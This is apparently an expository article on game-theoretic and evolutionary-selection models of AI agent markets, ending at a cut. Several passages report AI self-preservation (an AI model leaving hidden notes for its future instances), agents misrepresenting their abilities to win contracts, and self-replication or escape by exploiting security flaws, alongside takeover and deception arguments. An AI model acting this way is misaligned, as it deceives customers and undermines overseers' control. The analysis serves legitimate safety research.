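# Repeated strategic interaction and market selection in models of AI agents

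## The two kinds of model and the assumptions that separate them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with little supervision. Many such plans involve other agents. Agents may trade with each other, negotiate a delivery date, or share a pool of computing time with a few hundred others. Researchers mostly use one of two kinds of model to predict the results of these interactions. A repeated-game model treats the agents as players who face one another many times and can base each move on what happened before. A selection model treats them as types that become more or less common according to how well they do, whether or not any of them reasons about the others. The two kinds of model can give opposite predictions from the same payoffs.

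An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. Neither controls the agent completely. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this difficulty to an incomplete contract, because a designer cannot specify the right reward for every circumstance and so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is optimizing. Both kinds of model nevertheless start by specifying what each agent gets from each outcome, which for AI agents is partly a guess.

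### A single game

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's complete rule for choosing actions. Suppose two agents have agreed to swap datasets, and each must send its file before it can inspect the other's. To cooperate is to send a good file, and to defect is to send junk. The payoffs, with the row agent's first, are these:

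| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields nothing. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and two agents that both follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. It also shows that a plain exchange of goods has this structure, so any market for mutually beneficial trades has to overcome or avoid the dilemma.

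Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium need not be good for any of the players. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, developed the idea for players who act independently, without forming coalitions or communicating.

### Playing the game again

In a repeated game the same players face the same game many times, and a strategy can make each move depend on earlier ones. To compare a payoff now with a payoff later, theorists use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written $\delta$, which says how much a payoff in the next round counts against the same payoff now. A stream of payoffs $u_1, u_2, u_3, \dots$ is then worth

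$$u_1 + \delta u_2 + \delta^2 u_3 + \dots$$

A discount factor of 0.9 can stand for impatience or for a 10 percent chance that the current round is the last. The second reading goes back to the game's beginnings. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times. The colleagues did not defect throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash wrote to Flood and Dresher that a game of indefinite length amounts to one with a fixed chance of ending after each round, or to one with a fixed rate of interest on payoffs.

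Nash's comments also described the strategy that theorists now call grim, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. Suppose both dataset-swapping agents follow it, with $\delta = 0.9$. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, for a discounted total of $3/(1 - 0.9) = 30$. An agent that sends junk in the first round gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of $5 + 0.9/(1 - 0.9) = 14$. Many papers multiply these totals by $1 - \delta$ to get a per-round average, here 3 against 1.4. Cheating later does not help, because the same comparison applies from the round when the cheating starts.

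So cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, although the payoff table has not changed, because defecting now leads to a penalty in later rounds. Two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the players are patient enough and monitoring (what each player can observe of the others' past actions) is good enough, and this example easily meets both conditions.

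### Selection without strategy

Now take away the memory and the planning. In a large population, half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. Chance alone decides who meets whom, each pair plays once, and the next generation contains more of whichever type did better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the standard rule for that last step. If a type has share $p$ and average success $W$, and the whole population has average success $\overline{W}$, the type's next share is

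$$p' = p\,\frac{W}{\overline{W}}.$$

If the payoff table above measures success, cooperators average $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.5$ and defectors average $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 3$. The population average is 2.25. The cooperators' share therefore falls from one half to $0.5 \times 1.5/2.25$, or one third. It falls to 18 percent in the next generation and 6 percent in the one after that.

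For small steps the rule becomes a differential equation, the replicator dynamics:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,\frac{W - \overline{W}}{\overline{W}}.$$

A type's share grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average. In this game, a defector's expected payoff exceeds a cooperator's by $1 + p$, where $p$ is the share of cooperators, so defectors always do better. Because each generation copies the more successful type more often, the share of cooperators keeps falling, and the average payoff falls with each generation, from 2.25 toward 1.

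The result extends beyond this table. Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that in any symmetric two-player game the replicator dynamics eventually eliminate every strictly dominated strategy, provided all strategies are present at the start. This condition is needed because the equation cannot create a missing type. A population of only cooperators stays that way until a defector enters, perhaps through a copying error or a rival developer's new product.

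Selection can work through imitation as well as literal reproduction. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the same equation appears when players imitate each other according to a simple rule. Each player compares its last payoff with that of another player chosen at random. If the other player did better, the first switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference, which it can do without predicting anything.

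The copying can be quite direct for AI agents. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that selection already happens in ordinary practice. A training loop can keep the instances whose actions earned a reward and drop the rest, and a customer can give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. The mechanism is plausible, but they add that nobody has yet shown that it produced the behavior of actual language models. Their model has no game between agents. Each copy's success depends on its action and on an outside circumstance that no copy can influence, so selection can operate without an opponent.

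Payoff tables look the same in both kinds of model, but "payoff" means something different in each. In a repeated game, a payoff of 5 measures how much a player values an outcome, whereas in a selection model it measures how many copies, customers or dollars of capital a type gains from that outcome. An agent could therefore serve its principal perfectly and still become less common if the outcomes its principal values don't lead to agents being copied.

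### Markets in which nobody is anybody

Selection models often place their agents in an anonymous market, where agents respond only to prices or other aggregates and cannot recognize, reward or punish a particular agent. For example, ten thousand agents selling computing time might all earn more if each held back some supply. If one of them doubles its sales instead, total supply rises by one part in ten thousand and the price barely moves. The other sellers see only the price, so they cannot tell that anyone has increased its sales, let alone who. Even if they could, their only available response would be to sell more themselves, which would lower the price for every seller, not just the one they wanted to punish.

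Celentani and Pesendorfer (1996) formalize this in *Reputation in Dynamic Games*. They call a game anonymous when a single small player's deviation leaves the public history unchanged. When the same anonymous game is repeated every round, a small player's action today cannot affect how others treat it tomorrow, so it chooses the action with the highest payoff in the current round, even if players live forever. In the swap between two agents, a discount factor of 0.9 gave heavy weight to the future penalty for cheating. Here there is no such penalty, so even a discount factor of 0.99 would make no difference.

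A market with many participants is not necessarily anonymous. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, start from the paradox that a model with finitely many agents, however many, can have radically different equilibria from a model with a continuum of them. The paradox disappears when players observe one another's actions with noise that does not fade too quickly as the population grows. Green (1982), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, likewise found that firms in a large market are not visible enough to sustain strategic arrangements among themselves, except when extraordinarily precise information is available. That exception deserves more weight for software agents than for the firms Green had in mind, because a platform that logs every transaction by account may come close to supplying such information.

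Anonymity and selection are separate ideas, though they often appear together. Perfectly rational, far-sighted players can trade in an anonymous market, and selection can act on agents that know one another well.

### Five assumptions

In their standard forms the two kinds of model differ on five points.

| | Repeated-game model | Selection model in an anonymous market |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents recognize one another? | Yes | No |
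| Do they meet again? | Yes, the same players many times | Not knowingly: chance picks the partner, or there is only a price |
| What do they observe? | Others' past actions, exactly or with errors | Prices, totals and perhaps their own results |
| Do they look ahead? | Yes, they weigh later payoffs against present ones | They need not |
| When does change happen? | Within an agent's life, as it responds to what others did | Between generations, as types spread or disappear |

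Each of these can vary while the rest stay put, and the results that vary one at a time are the most instructive.

*Decentralized Trading, Strategic Behaviour and the Walrasian Outcome* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1990) examines the role of recognition while holding the market fixed. A finite number of traders meet in pairs and bargain without frictions. If their behavior depends only on the time and on which traders are present, the competitive outcome is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning one that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. If traders also take account of who their partner is and what happened earlier, noncompetitive equilibria also exist. Anonymity here depends on what information traders use, which for an AI agent is partly a design decision. A developer who gives an agent a memory of its counterparties changes the market a little, even if the platform's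 rules stay the same.

Agents can meet repeatedly without recognizing each other. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, by Sugaya and Wolitzky, models a population whose members repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with random, anonymous partners, and some members may be types that always take the same action. Under a smoothness condition on the distribution of the number of such types, cooperation is impossible. Fixed partners can sustain cooperation, even among agents that don't reason strategically. In Martin Nowak and Robert May's lattice models, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each agent plays only its neighbors. Suppose mutual cooperation yields 1.1, mutual defection 0.1, and cooperating against a defector 0. If defecting against a cooperator yields 2.8, everyone ends up defecting, but if it yields 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely. Defection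 strictly dominates in both cases, so the total defection in the replicator example owes a good deal to random matching.

Agents may observe anything from a full record of everyone's moves to a single price, and how much they need to observe depends partly on who the players are. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study clients who take advice from AI models and cannot tell which model advised their opponents. Cooperation can still survive when the game is repeated, because the players that matter are the providers of the advice.

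The two kinds of model differ most sharply in whether they assume foresight. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), language-model agents enter an auction with fixed bids. Agents that bid more than a job is worth to them lose wealth until they become insolvent and drop out. This pushes the surviving bids toward the value of the work, even though no agent revises its own bid. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) examines whether off-the-shelf reasoning agents, with no extra training, settle stably on a Nash equilibrium in repeated interaction. That question makes sense only for agents that form expectations about one another.

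The line between change within a life and change between generations is the hardest of the five to draw for software. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) clearly models change between generations, because each new agent inherits a mutated copy of an existing agent's prompt. But Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude, Anthropic's model, expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. A modeler could count such a note as one agent's learning or as the next agent's inheritance, and that choice determines which kind of model the behavior belongs to. Some recent work deliberately combines assumptions from both kinds. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), for example, lets selection act on inherited rules that restrict trade with selfish partners.

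## How an anonymous market selects among AI agents

Economists used selection to explain behavior long before software agents existed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. Someone who knows which road has the stations can predict where there will be traffic farther out, even though the travelers didn't plan their routes. Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) applied similar reasoning to firms. A firm may set its prices by habit or by chance. If it happens to do what a well-informed profit maximizer would do, it prospers and expands. Otherwise it loses money and closes unless someone outside keeps funding it. Friedman concluded that economists can therefore treat surviving firms as if they maximized profit.

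This idea, that competition moves wealth toward those who decide well until they dominate, became known as the market selection hypothesis. It is appealing for AI agents because it requires no knowledge of what goes on inside them. Neither Alchian nor Friedman proved it. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), and Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), worked out when it holds for accurate forecasting, which is one kind of good decision.

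### Wealth shares and relative entropy

Suppose a group of AI trading agents bets every round on whether a shipment will arrive on time. Agent $i$ owns a share $w_i$ of the group's wealth and believes that the shipment will be on time with probability $b_i$. It puts the fraction $b_i$ of its wealth on "on time" and the rest on "late". The agents that bet on the actual outcome then divide all the money in proportion to their stakes. If total wealth is 1, the amount on "on time" is $q = \sum_i w_i b_i$, which is also the price of a claim that pays 1 if the shipment is on time. After the shipment arrives, agent $i$'s new share is

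$$w_i' = \frac{w_i b_i}{q} \ \text{ if on time,} \qquad w_i' = \frac{w_i (1-b_i)}{1-q} \ \text{ if late.}$$

This is the generation-by-generation selection rule again. An agent's success is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and the average success is the price. The rule is also Bayes' rule, with wealth shares in place of prior probabilities. The price therefore moves as a Bayesian learner's estimate would, even though no agent changes its beliefs.

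To compare two agents, A and B, divide one share by the other, and the price cancels. Each round multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by $b_A/b_B$ or by $(1-b_A)/(1-b_B)$, so the logarithm of the ratio grows by addition. If the true probability is $p$, its average change per round is

$$p\ln\frac{b_A}{b_B} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-b_A}{1-b_B} = D(p\,\|\,b_B) - D(p\,\|\,b_A),$$

where

$$D(p\,\|\,b) = p\ln\frac{p}{b} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}.$$

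$D$ is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, of the belief from the truth. With more than two outcomes, it is the sum of $P(s)\ln\,(P(s)/Q(s))$ over every outcome $s$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Swapping the two sets usually changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

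Suppose the true probability is 0.7, A believes it is 0.7, and B believes it is 0.5. A's relative entropy is zero, and B's is $0.7\ln 1.4 + 0.3\ln 0.6$, or about 0.082 nats. After 100 rounds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's wealth to B's is typically about 8.2 if they started with equal wealth. A is then typically about $e^{8.2}$, or more than 3,600, times richer. B is still ahead if 60 or fewer of the 100 shipments arrive on time, which happens about 2 percent of the time.

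The market can select among agents even if none of them has the correct belief. An agent that believes 0.8 is only 0.028 nats from the truth, so it also beats B. An agent that believes 0.9 is 0.154 nats away and loses to B, even though B believes only 0.5. Overconfidence is expensive in this market, and an agent that gives zero probability to something that then happens loses all its wealth at once.

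The derivation depends on the assumption that agents bet in proportion to their beliefs. At a price of 0.6, an agent with the correct belief of 0.7 would maximize its expected wealth by putting all its money on "on time" every round, but the first late shipment would bankrupt it. Betting in proportion to beliefs maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is the relevant measure when gains and losses compound. They also compound when a single shock hits every copy of an agent at once. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that when all traders save at the same rate, the market favors this logarithmic rule. A rational trader with a different appetite for risk can therefore lose out to a trader who isn't rational.

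### Patience and missing markets

Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, and so did Blume and Easley in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They found that appetite for risk then stops mattering for survival, provided that total resources stay bounded and the market is complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible outcome. The reason lies in how each trader spreads consumption over possible histories. All traders face the same prices, so each arranges its consumption $c$ until its discount factor to the power $t$, times the probability it gives to a history, times its marginal utility $u'(c)$, is proportional to the price of consumption after that history. Dividing A's condition by B's gives

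$$\frac{u_A'(c_A)}{u_B'(c_B)} = k\left(\frac{\delta_B}{\delta_A}\right)^{t}\frac{P_B(\text{history})}{P_A(\text{history})},$$

with $k$ a constant. The logarithm of the right-hand side drifts each round by the difference between B's and A's values of

$$\ln\delta - D(p\,\|\,b).$$

If B's value is higher, the ratio grows without limit. With bounded resources that can happen only if A's consumption shrinks toward zero.

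Patience and accuracy therefore trade off at a definite rate. Suppose the accurate agent has a discount factor of 0.90 and the coin-flipper has one of 0.99. The coin-flipper gains $\ln(0.99/0.90)$, or 0.095 nats a round, from its greater patience and loses only 0.082 through bad forecasts. The accurate agent therefore eventually vanishes. A deployed trading agent's patience may have little to do with its own preferences. The arithmetic is the same if the accurate agent's principal withdraws a tenth of the account each round and the coin-flipper's principal withdraws a hundredth.

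The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. Suppose the agents cannot bet on lateness and can only buy shares in the shipping company. They all earn the same return per dollar, so accuracy gives no advantage, and the agents that reinvest the most grow fastest. An agent might reinvest more because it overestimates the return. If it reinvests 95 percent while an accurate agent reinvests 90 percent, it will be more than 200 times richer after 100 rounds. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper gives examples of incomplete markets where traders with mistaken beliefs drive out accurate ones.

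### What the customer pays for

Most markets for AI services are incomplete. A customer who buys a legal summary from an agent, for example, usually has no claim that pays out if the summary is wrong. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, published in October 2026, shows what selection can do in such a market.

Twenty agents, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions such as the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. The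 agents had no memory and no information about how payment worked or how well they were doing, so they could not have been deliberately exploiting the payment rule.

In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent broke even at 80 percent accuracy. In the token condition, wrong answers were free, but each token of output (a word or part of one) cost 1 unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. A neutral condition had no money, and the experimenters replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

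| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy condition** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Token condition** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral condition** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token condition, although nothing in that condition penalized accuracy. Agents that write out their working get more answers right but use more tokens, and the correlation between accuracy and token use across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. Charging for tokens therefore selected against accuracy. Late prompts in the token condition contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs, although turnover was almost identical.

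The neutral condition is the best part of the design because it shows what rewriting does without selection. Accuracy there rose from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, that change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model may tend to write more careful prompts whenever someone asks it to rewrite one. The same tendency may explain some of the improvement in the accuracy condition. The final accuracy gap between the two conditions, 94 versus 67 percent, was significant, but the gap in token use was not. The collapse in the token condition is stronger evidence of selection because it runs against any tendency to write more careful prompts.

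The agents never traded or spoke with one another, and the paper compares the setup to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. The experiment used one model and one task, and a real customer would probably notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more worrying for work that customers can't or don't check. A developer who tries cheaper configurations for such work and keeps the profitable ones would be doing much the same thing as the experimenters.

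### An auction that prices intermediate work

A designer can respond by pricing more of what matters. *Economy of Minds* does this for tasks that take several steps. Each agent consists of two prompts to a shared model, a fixed bid, and a balance. One prompt determines whether the agent enters the auction at a given stage of the task, and the other determines what it does if it wins. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous agent to act and collects any reward that its own action brings. An agent can therefore profit without finishing the task, as long as it leaves the work in a state that the next agent will pay to take over.

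Between tasks, every agent pays rent. Agents with negative balances disappear, and new ones arrive with prompts that either vary a rich agent's prompt or repair a failed agent's. The first time a newcomer is eligible to act, it bids slightly more than the highest rival bid, so it wins once and gets a trial.

Suppose a job is worth 10 to the best available agent, and the current winner bids 7. That agent earns 3 per job, gets rich and becomes a parent. A variation on it enters at 7.4, takes over the jobs and earns 2.6 on each. Bids keep climbing this way until a newcomer enters at, say, 10.3, loses 0.3 per job and goes bankrupt. The paper's theorem makes this precise. If $V^*$ is the value of the job to the best eligible agent, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest amount by which a newcomer can outbid its rivals, and $\beta_\infty$ is the highest bid among agents that keep winning the job forever,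 then with probability 1

$$V^* - \varepsilon_{\max} \le \beta_\infty \le V^*.$$

The upper limit follows from the law of large numbers, because an agent that pays more than a job is worth on average must eventually run out of money. The lower limit holds because an agent with a positive average profit has some chance of never going broke. If bids stayed too low, good newcomers would keep getting that chance, and eventually one of them would survive.

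This is a market selection theorem for bids, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. The same situation has to recur forever, and a nearly optimal newcomer has to keep arriving with positive probability, so the theorem assumes a supply of good agents without explaining where they come from. Payoffs must also be stationary, which is hard to satisfy here because a job's value includes the next winner's bid, and those bids change as the population turns over. The appendix shows that bankruptcy may not remove a group of colluding agents. Payments within the group cancel out, so the group can last as long as its outside income covers its costs (sellers who collude on prices are a separate problem).

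In the experiments, the auction improved weak agents. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs started at 15.9 percent correct and reached a mean of 43.9 percent, with 57.0 percent in the best run. The same underlying model scores 51.9 percent working alone without those limits, more than the population's mean. The ablations, which removed one component at a time, are more informative about selection. On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5 percent. It averaged 48.0 percent without the auction, 33.5 without copies of successful agents, and 26.0 without repaired versions of failed ones. Most of the benefit on that task came from how new agents entered, and comparatively little came from the bidding.

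### Machines that make machines

In both of these experiments, people's software does the copying and the agents only do the work. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study an economy in which AI systems also help produce more AI systems. They mean this as a stylized picture of automated production, which could include using AI to train new AI.

The model economy uses hardware $H$ and electricity $E$, whose total supply is fixed at 1, to produce output $F(H,E)$. Output can be consumed by people or turned into new hardware. Production uses up the old hardware, so some output has to replace it, and people consume the rest, $F(H,1) - H$. Suppose, for example, that output is $4HE/(H+E)$. One unit of hardware then produces 2 units of output, of which 1 replaces the hardware and 1 goes to consumers. Consumers get less with any other amount of hardware. With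 3 units, output is 3, and replacing the hardware takes all of it.

Each firm runs one machine, which is a unit of hardware plus the AI inside it. The firm decides how much electricity to buy, and it can always shut the machine off by buying none. The AI decides how to divide the output, and a single number $h$ fully describes it. The first $h$ units of output become new machines, and the rest becomes consumption goods. Each new machine runs a copy of the code of the machine that made it. The efficient machine has $h = 1$, because it replaces itself exactly once.

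Firms and consumers take prices as given, as in any anonymous market. Ely and Szentes look for competitive equilibria, in which supply equals demand and firms earn zero profit, and check whether each is evolutionarily stable. Suppose a few machines with a slightly different $h$ appear, perhaps through a copying error. The equilibrium is stable if these mutants do not multiply faster than the ordinary machines, each of which leaves one successor.

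The outcome depends on how much buyers know. If the AI is fully transparent, each type of machine can have its own price. In the illustration, electricity costs 1 per unit, and a mutant machine with $h = 1.2$ and a full unit of electricity makes 1.2 copies of itself and 0.8 units of consumption goods. If buyers pay nothing for the copies, the firm takes in 0.8, spends 1 on electricity and loses money, so it switches the machine off. The efficient equilibrium is then stable. Transparency alone isn't enough, because stability also depends on the prices of machines that hardly anyone has built yet. If all types sold for 1, the firm would break even on the mutant and might as well keep running it, and the mutants would spread.

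If the AI is a black box, all machines sell at one price and get the same amount of electricity. Mutants with $h = 1.2$ then leave 1.2 successors each, so after ten generations there are about six times as many of them. This destabilizes the efficient equilibrium. The only stable equilibrium has so much hardware that replacing it uses up all output, leaving nothing for consumption. It is stable because each machine gets only enough electricity to replace itself, so no mutant can do better.

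In the intermediate case, buyers see a noisy signal of how many machines the seller's machine produced. The signal is the true number plus a random error between $-a$ and $a$. Efficient machines always produce 1, so their signals fall between $1-a$ and $1+a$, and buyers have no reason to treat signals within that range differently. Now take the worst case for a mutant with $h$ above 1, in which buyers destroy all of its copies whenever its signal falls outside the range. Its growth factor is still at least

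$$h\,G(1+a-h),$$

where $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is at most $x$. At $h = 1$ this equals 1. As $h$ rises above 1, the first factor increases in direct proportion, while the chance of detection at first increases much more slowly, because errors near the extreme are rare. A small enough mutation therefore always spreads. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines make nothing but machines.

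The speed of the takeover matters because people have longer to notice a slow one. If the errors have a triangular distribution with $a = 0.1$, a mutant with $h = 1.01$ grows by at least 0.5 percent per generation and doubles its share within about 140 generations. If monitoring is ten times as precise, the fastest growth that the formula guarantees is a hundred times slower, and doubling could take almost 14,000 generations. The proof also requires the probability of an error to fall smoothly to zero at the extremes. If errors are spread evenly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the formula gives the same mutant a growth factor of only 0.96, and strict enough pricing would eliminate it.

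The model is also limited because each buyer sees only one signal about one machine. A company that keeps records on a whole lineage, meaning all the copies and successors of one AI, could average thousands of signals and detect a 1 percent bias. For exact copies, it could compare the code with the original without understanding what the code does. Neither check helps much when an AI trains a successor whose code is supposed to be different. The theorem is best read as a warning about that case and about markets where nobody tracks lineages.

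### Breeding, deception and escape

Ely and Szentes's machines crowd out human consumption even though they have no goals. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that real AI systems could do something similar. Evolution by natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits spread faster than others. In his view, AI systems meet all three conditions. He predicts that competing companies will hand more and more decisions to whichever agents get results. An agent that breaks rules when it can get away with it has more options than one that never does, so he expects the most successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral constraints. He calls such agents "selfish", meaning that their behavior spreads their own traits at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it.

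The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept the three conditions but argue that selfishness does not follow from them. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in reproductive success, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient because people chose which dogs would reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication and test for it by asking who controls reproduction. By that test today's AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, release and retire. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, depending on what the breeders want. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

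Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between breeders does not change this, because customers and regulators shape what competition favors. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the cost of the resulting lawsuits contributed to its bankruptcy. The example works because plane crashes are public. In the simulated arithmetic market, people also controlled all reproduction, so the agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test. The population still became useless at arithmetic because the payment rule did not penalize errors. This counts against the idea that human control of reproduction is enough to get the traits people want. It does little to support Hendrycks's stronger claim, because being bad at arithmetic is not a form of power-seeking.

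Part of the dispute is about what "selfish" means. Boudry and Friederich would call an AI selfish if its own continued existence were among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. A machine with $h = 1.2$ is selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs. Markets could plausibly produce a great deal of selfishness in Hendrycks's sense without producing any in theirs.

The argument resumed in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels on AI systems that can evolve. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. An announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, without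 waiting for random mutations. On the other side of the argument, Boudry and Friederich hold that design makes evolution less blind and so less likely to produce selfish creatures. Design does make evolution faster, but whether the result is safer depends on the designer's goal. In the arithmetic experiment, the rewriting model wrote fluent, well-organized prompts, but what the market paid for did not guide its rewriting.

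Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) agreed that evolution deserves attention but considered the danger more distant than the paper did, and Boudry made the same case in a letter to the journal that published the paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI can test only what a system does, and behavioral tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. They wrote that this is not yet evolution but makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Given the stakes, they want regulators to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

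In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that breeders see only behavior, but replies that this was true of all breeding until recently and that dogs turned out well enough. Boudry is more critical of the appeal to precaution, and blames similar reasoning for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution caused by fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced. On deception, Boudry argues that a moth's misleading wing pattern serves the moth's genes because their future frequency depends on it, whereas a deployed language model has no such stake in whether anyone believes it.

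That last claim is too strong for models in a competitive market. Customers can renew an agent's contract because it exaggerated its results, and developers can copy whichever configuration won the most contracts. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes a study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more work as a result. Those agents rewrote their own instructions, so population-level selection was not the cause, but the study shows that a market can reward deception. Boudry is more convincing in arguing that a single escape is not evolution. A reader's comment under Boudry's post cites an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. For selection to take over, escaped systems would also have to make copies that vary, inherit traits and compete over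 many generations.

The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralized control over how AI systems reproduce, and Boudry endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The remaining question is when a system counts as evolving. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds, and they propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. In the arithmetic market, an assessment of the model alone would have detected no evolution, because the model never changed while the prompts varied, passed to successors and spread according to profit.

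## Selection when copies share risks and humans reward conduct

An agent that staked all its money on the more likely outcome in the shipment market went bankrupt at the first late delivery. A group of copies can fail in the same way. If a platform tightens its rules, every copy of a model that breaks them may lose its job on the same day. Brennan and Lo's *The Origin of Behavior* (2011) modeled selection under shared risks like this one to explain behavior in animals from ants to people. In November 2026, Lo and Chaoyi Zhao applied the model to AI in three papers, one of them written with Brennan. Their results are theorems and simulations, and the only systems they trained were small neural networks.

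### Why the fastest-growing lineage splits its copies

Brennan and colleagues consider an assistant that is asked to share a document. Sending the document completes the task, but withholding it follows a rule of conduct. The assistant runs as a lineage of many copies, and each copy makes its own choice. Humans then reward one of the two actions for all copies in that generation. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves $m$ copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

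Suppose humans reward sending in a random 80 percent of generations, and a share $f$ of the copies sends. The lineage grows by a factor of $mf$ in those generations and by $m(1-f)$ in the others. Its average logarithmic growth per generation is therefore

$$\ln m + 0.8\ln f + 0.2\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest where $0.8/f = 0.2/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.8$. If $m = 2$, a lineage typically grows by 21 percent per generation when it splits its copies 80/20 between sending and withholding, by 16 percent when it splits them 90/10, and not at all when it splits them evenly. A lineage whose copies all send doubles every generation until humans reward withholding, which happens after five generations on average, and then dies out.

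A copy in the 80/20 lineage takes the rewarded action only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ percent of the time, while a copy that always sends takes it 80 percent of the time. The lineage that always sends also has the larger expected size, because its expected growth factor is 1.6, compared with 1.36 for the 80/20 lineage. But that larger average comes from a few very lucky runs, and the lineage that always sends has only about a 1 percent chance of surviving 20 generations.

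Choosing each action as often as it pays off is called probability matching. Any other split reduces the lineage's growth by the relative entropy of that split from the reward frequencies, the same quantity that ranked the betting agents. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) point out in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* that people often match in laboratory tasks, but many other species stick with the better option. They looked for the explanation in cognitive constraints, so matching by an AI agent would not by itself be evidence of selection under shared risk.

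### How much of the risk is shared

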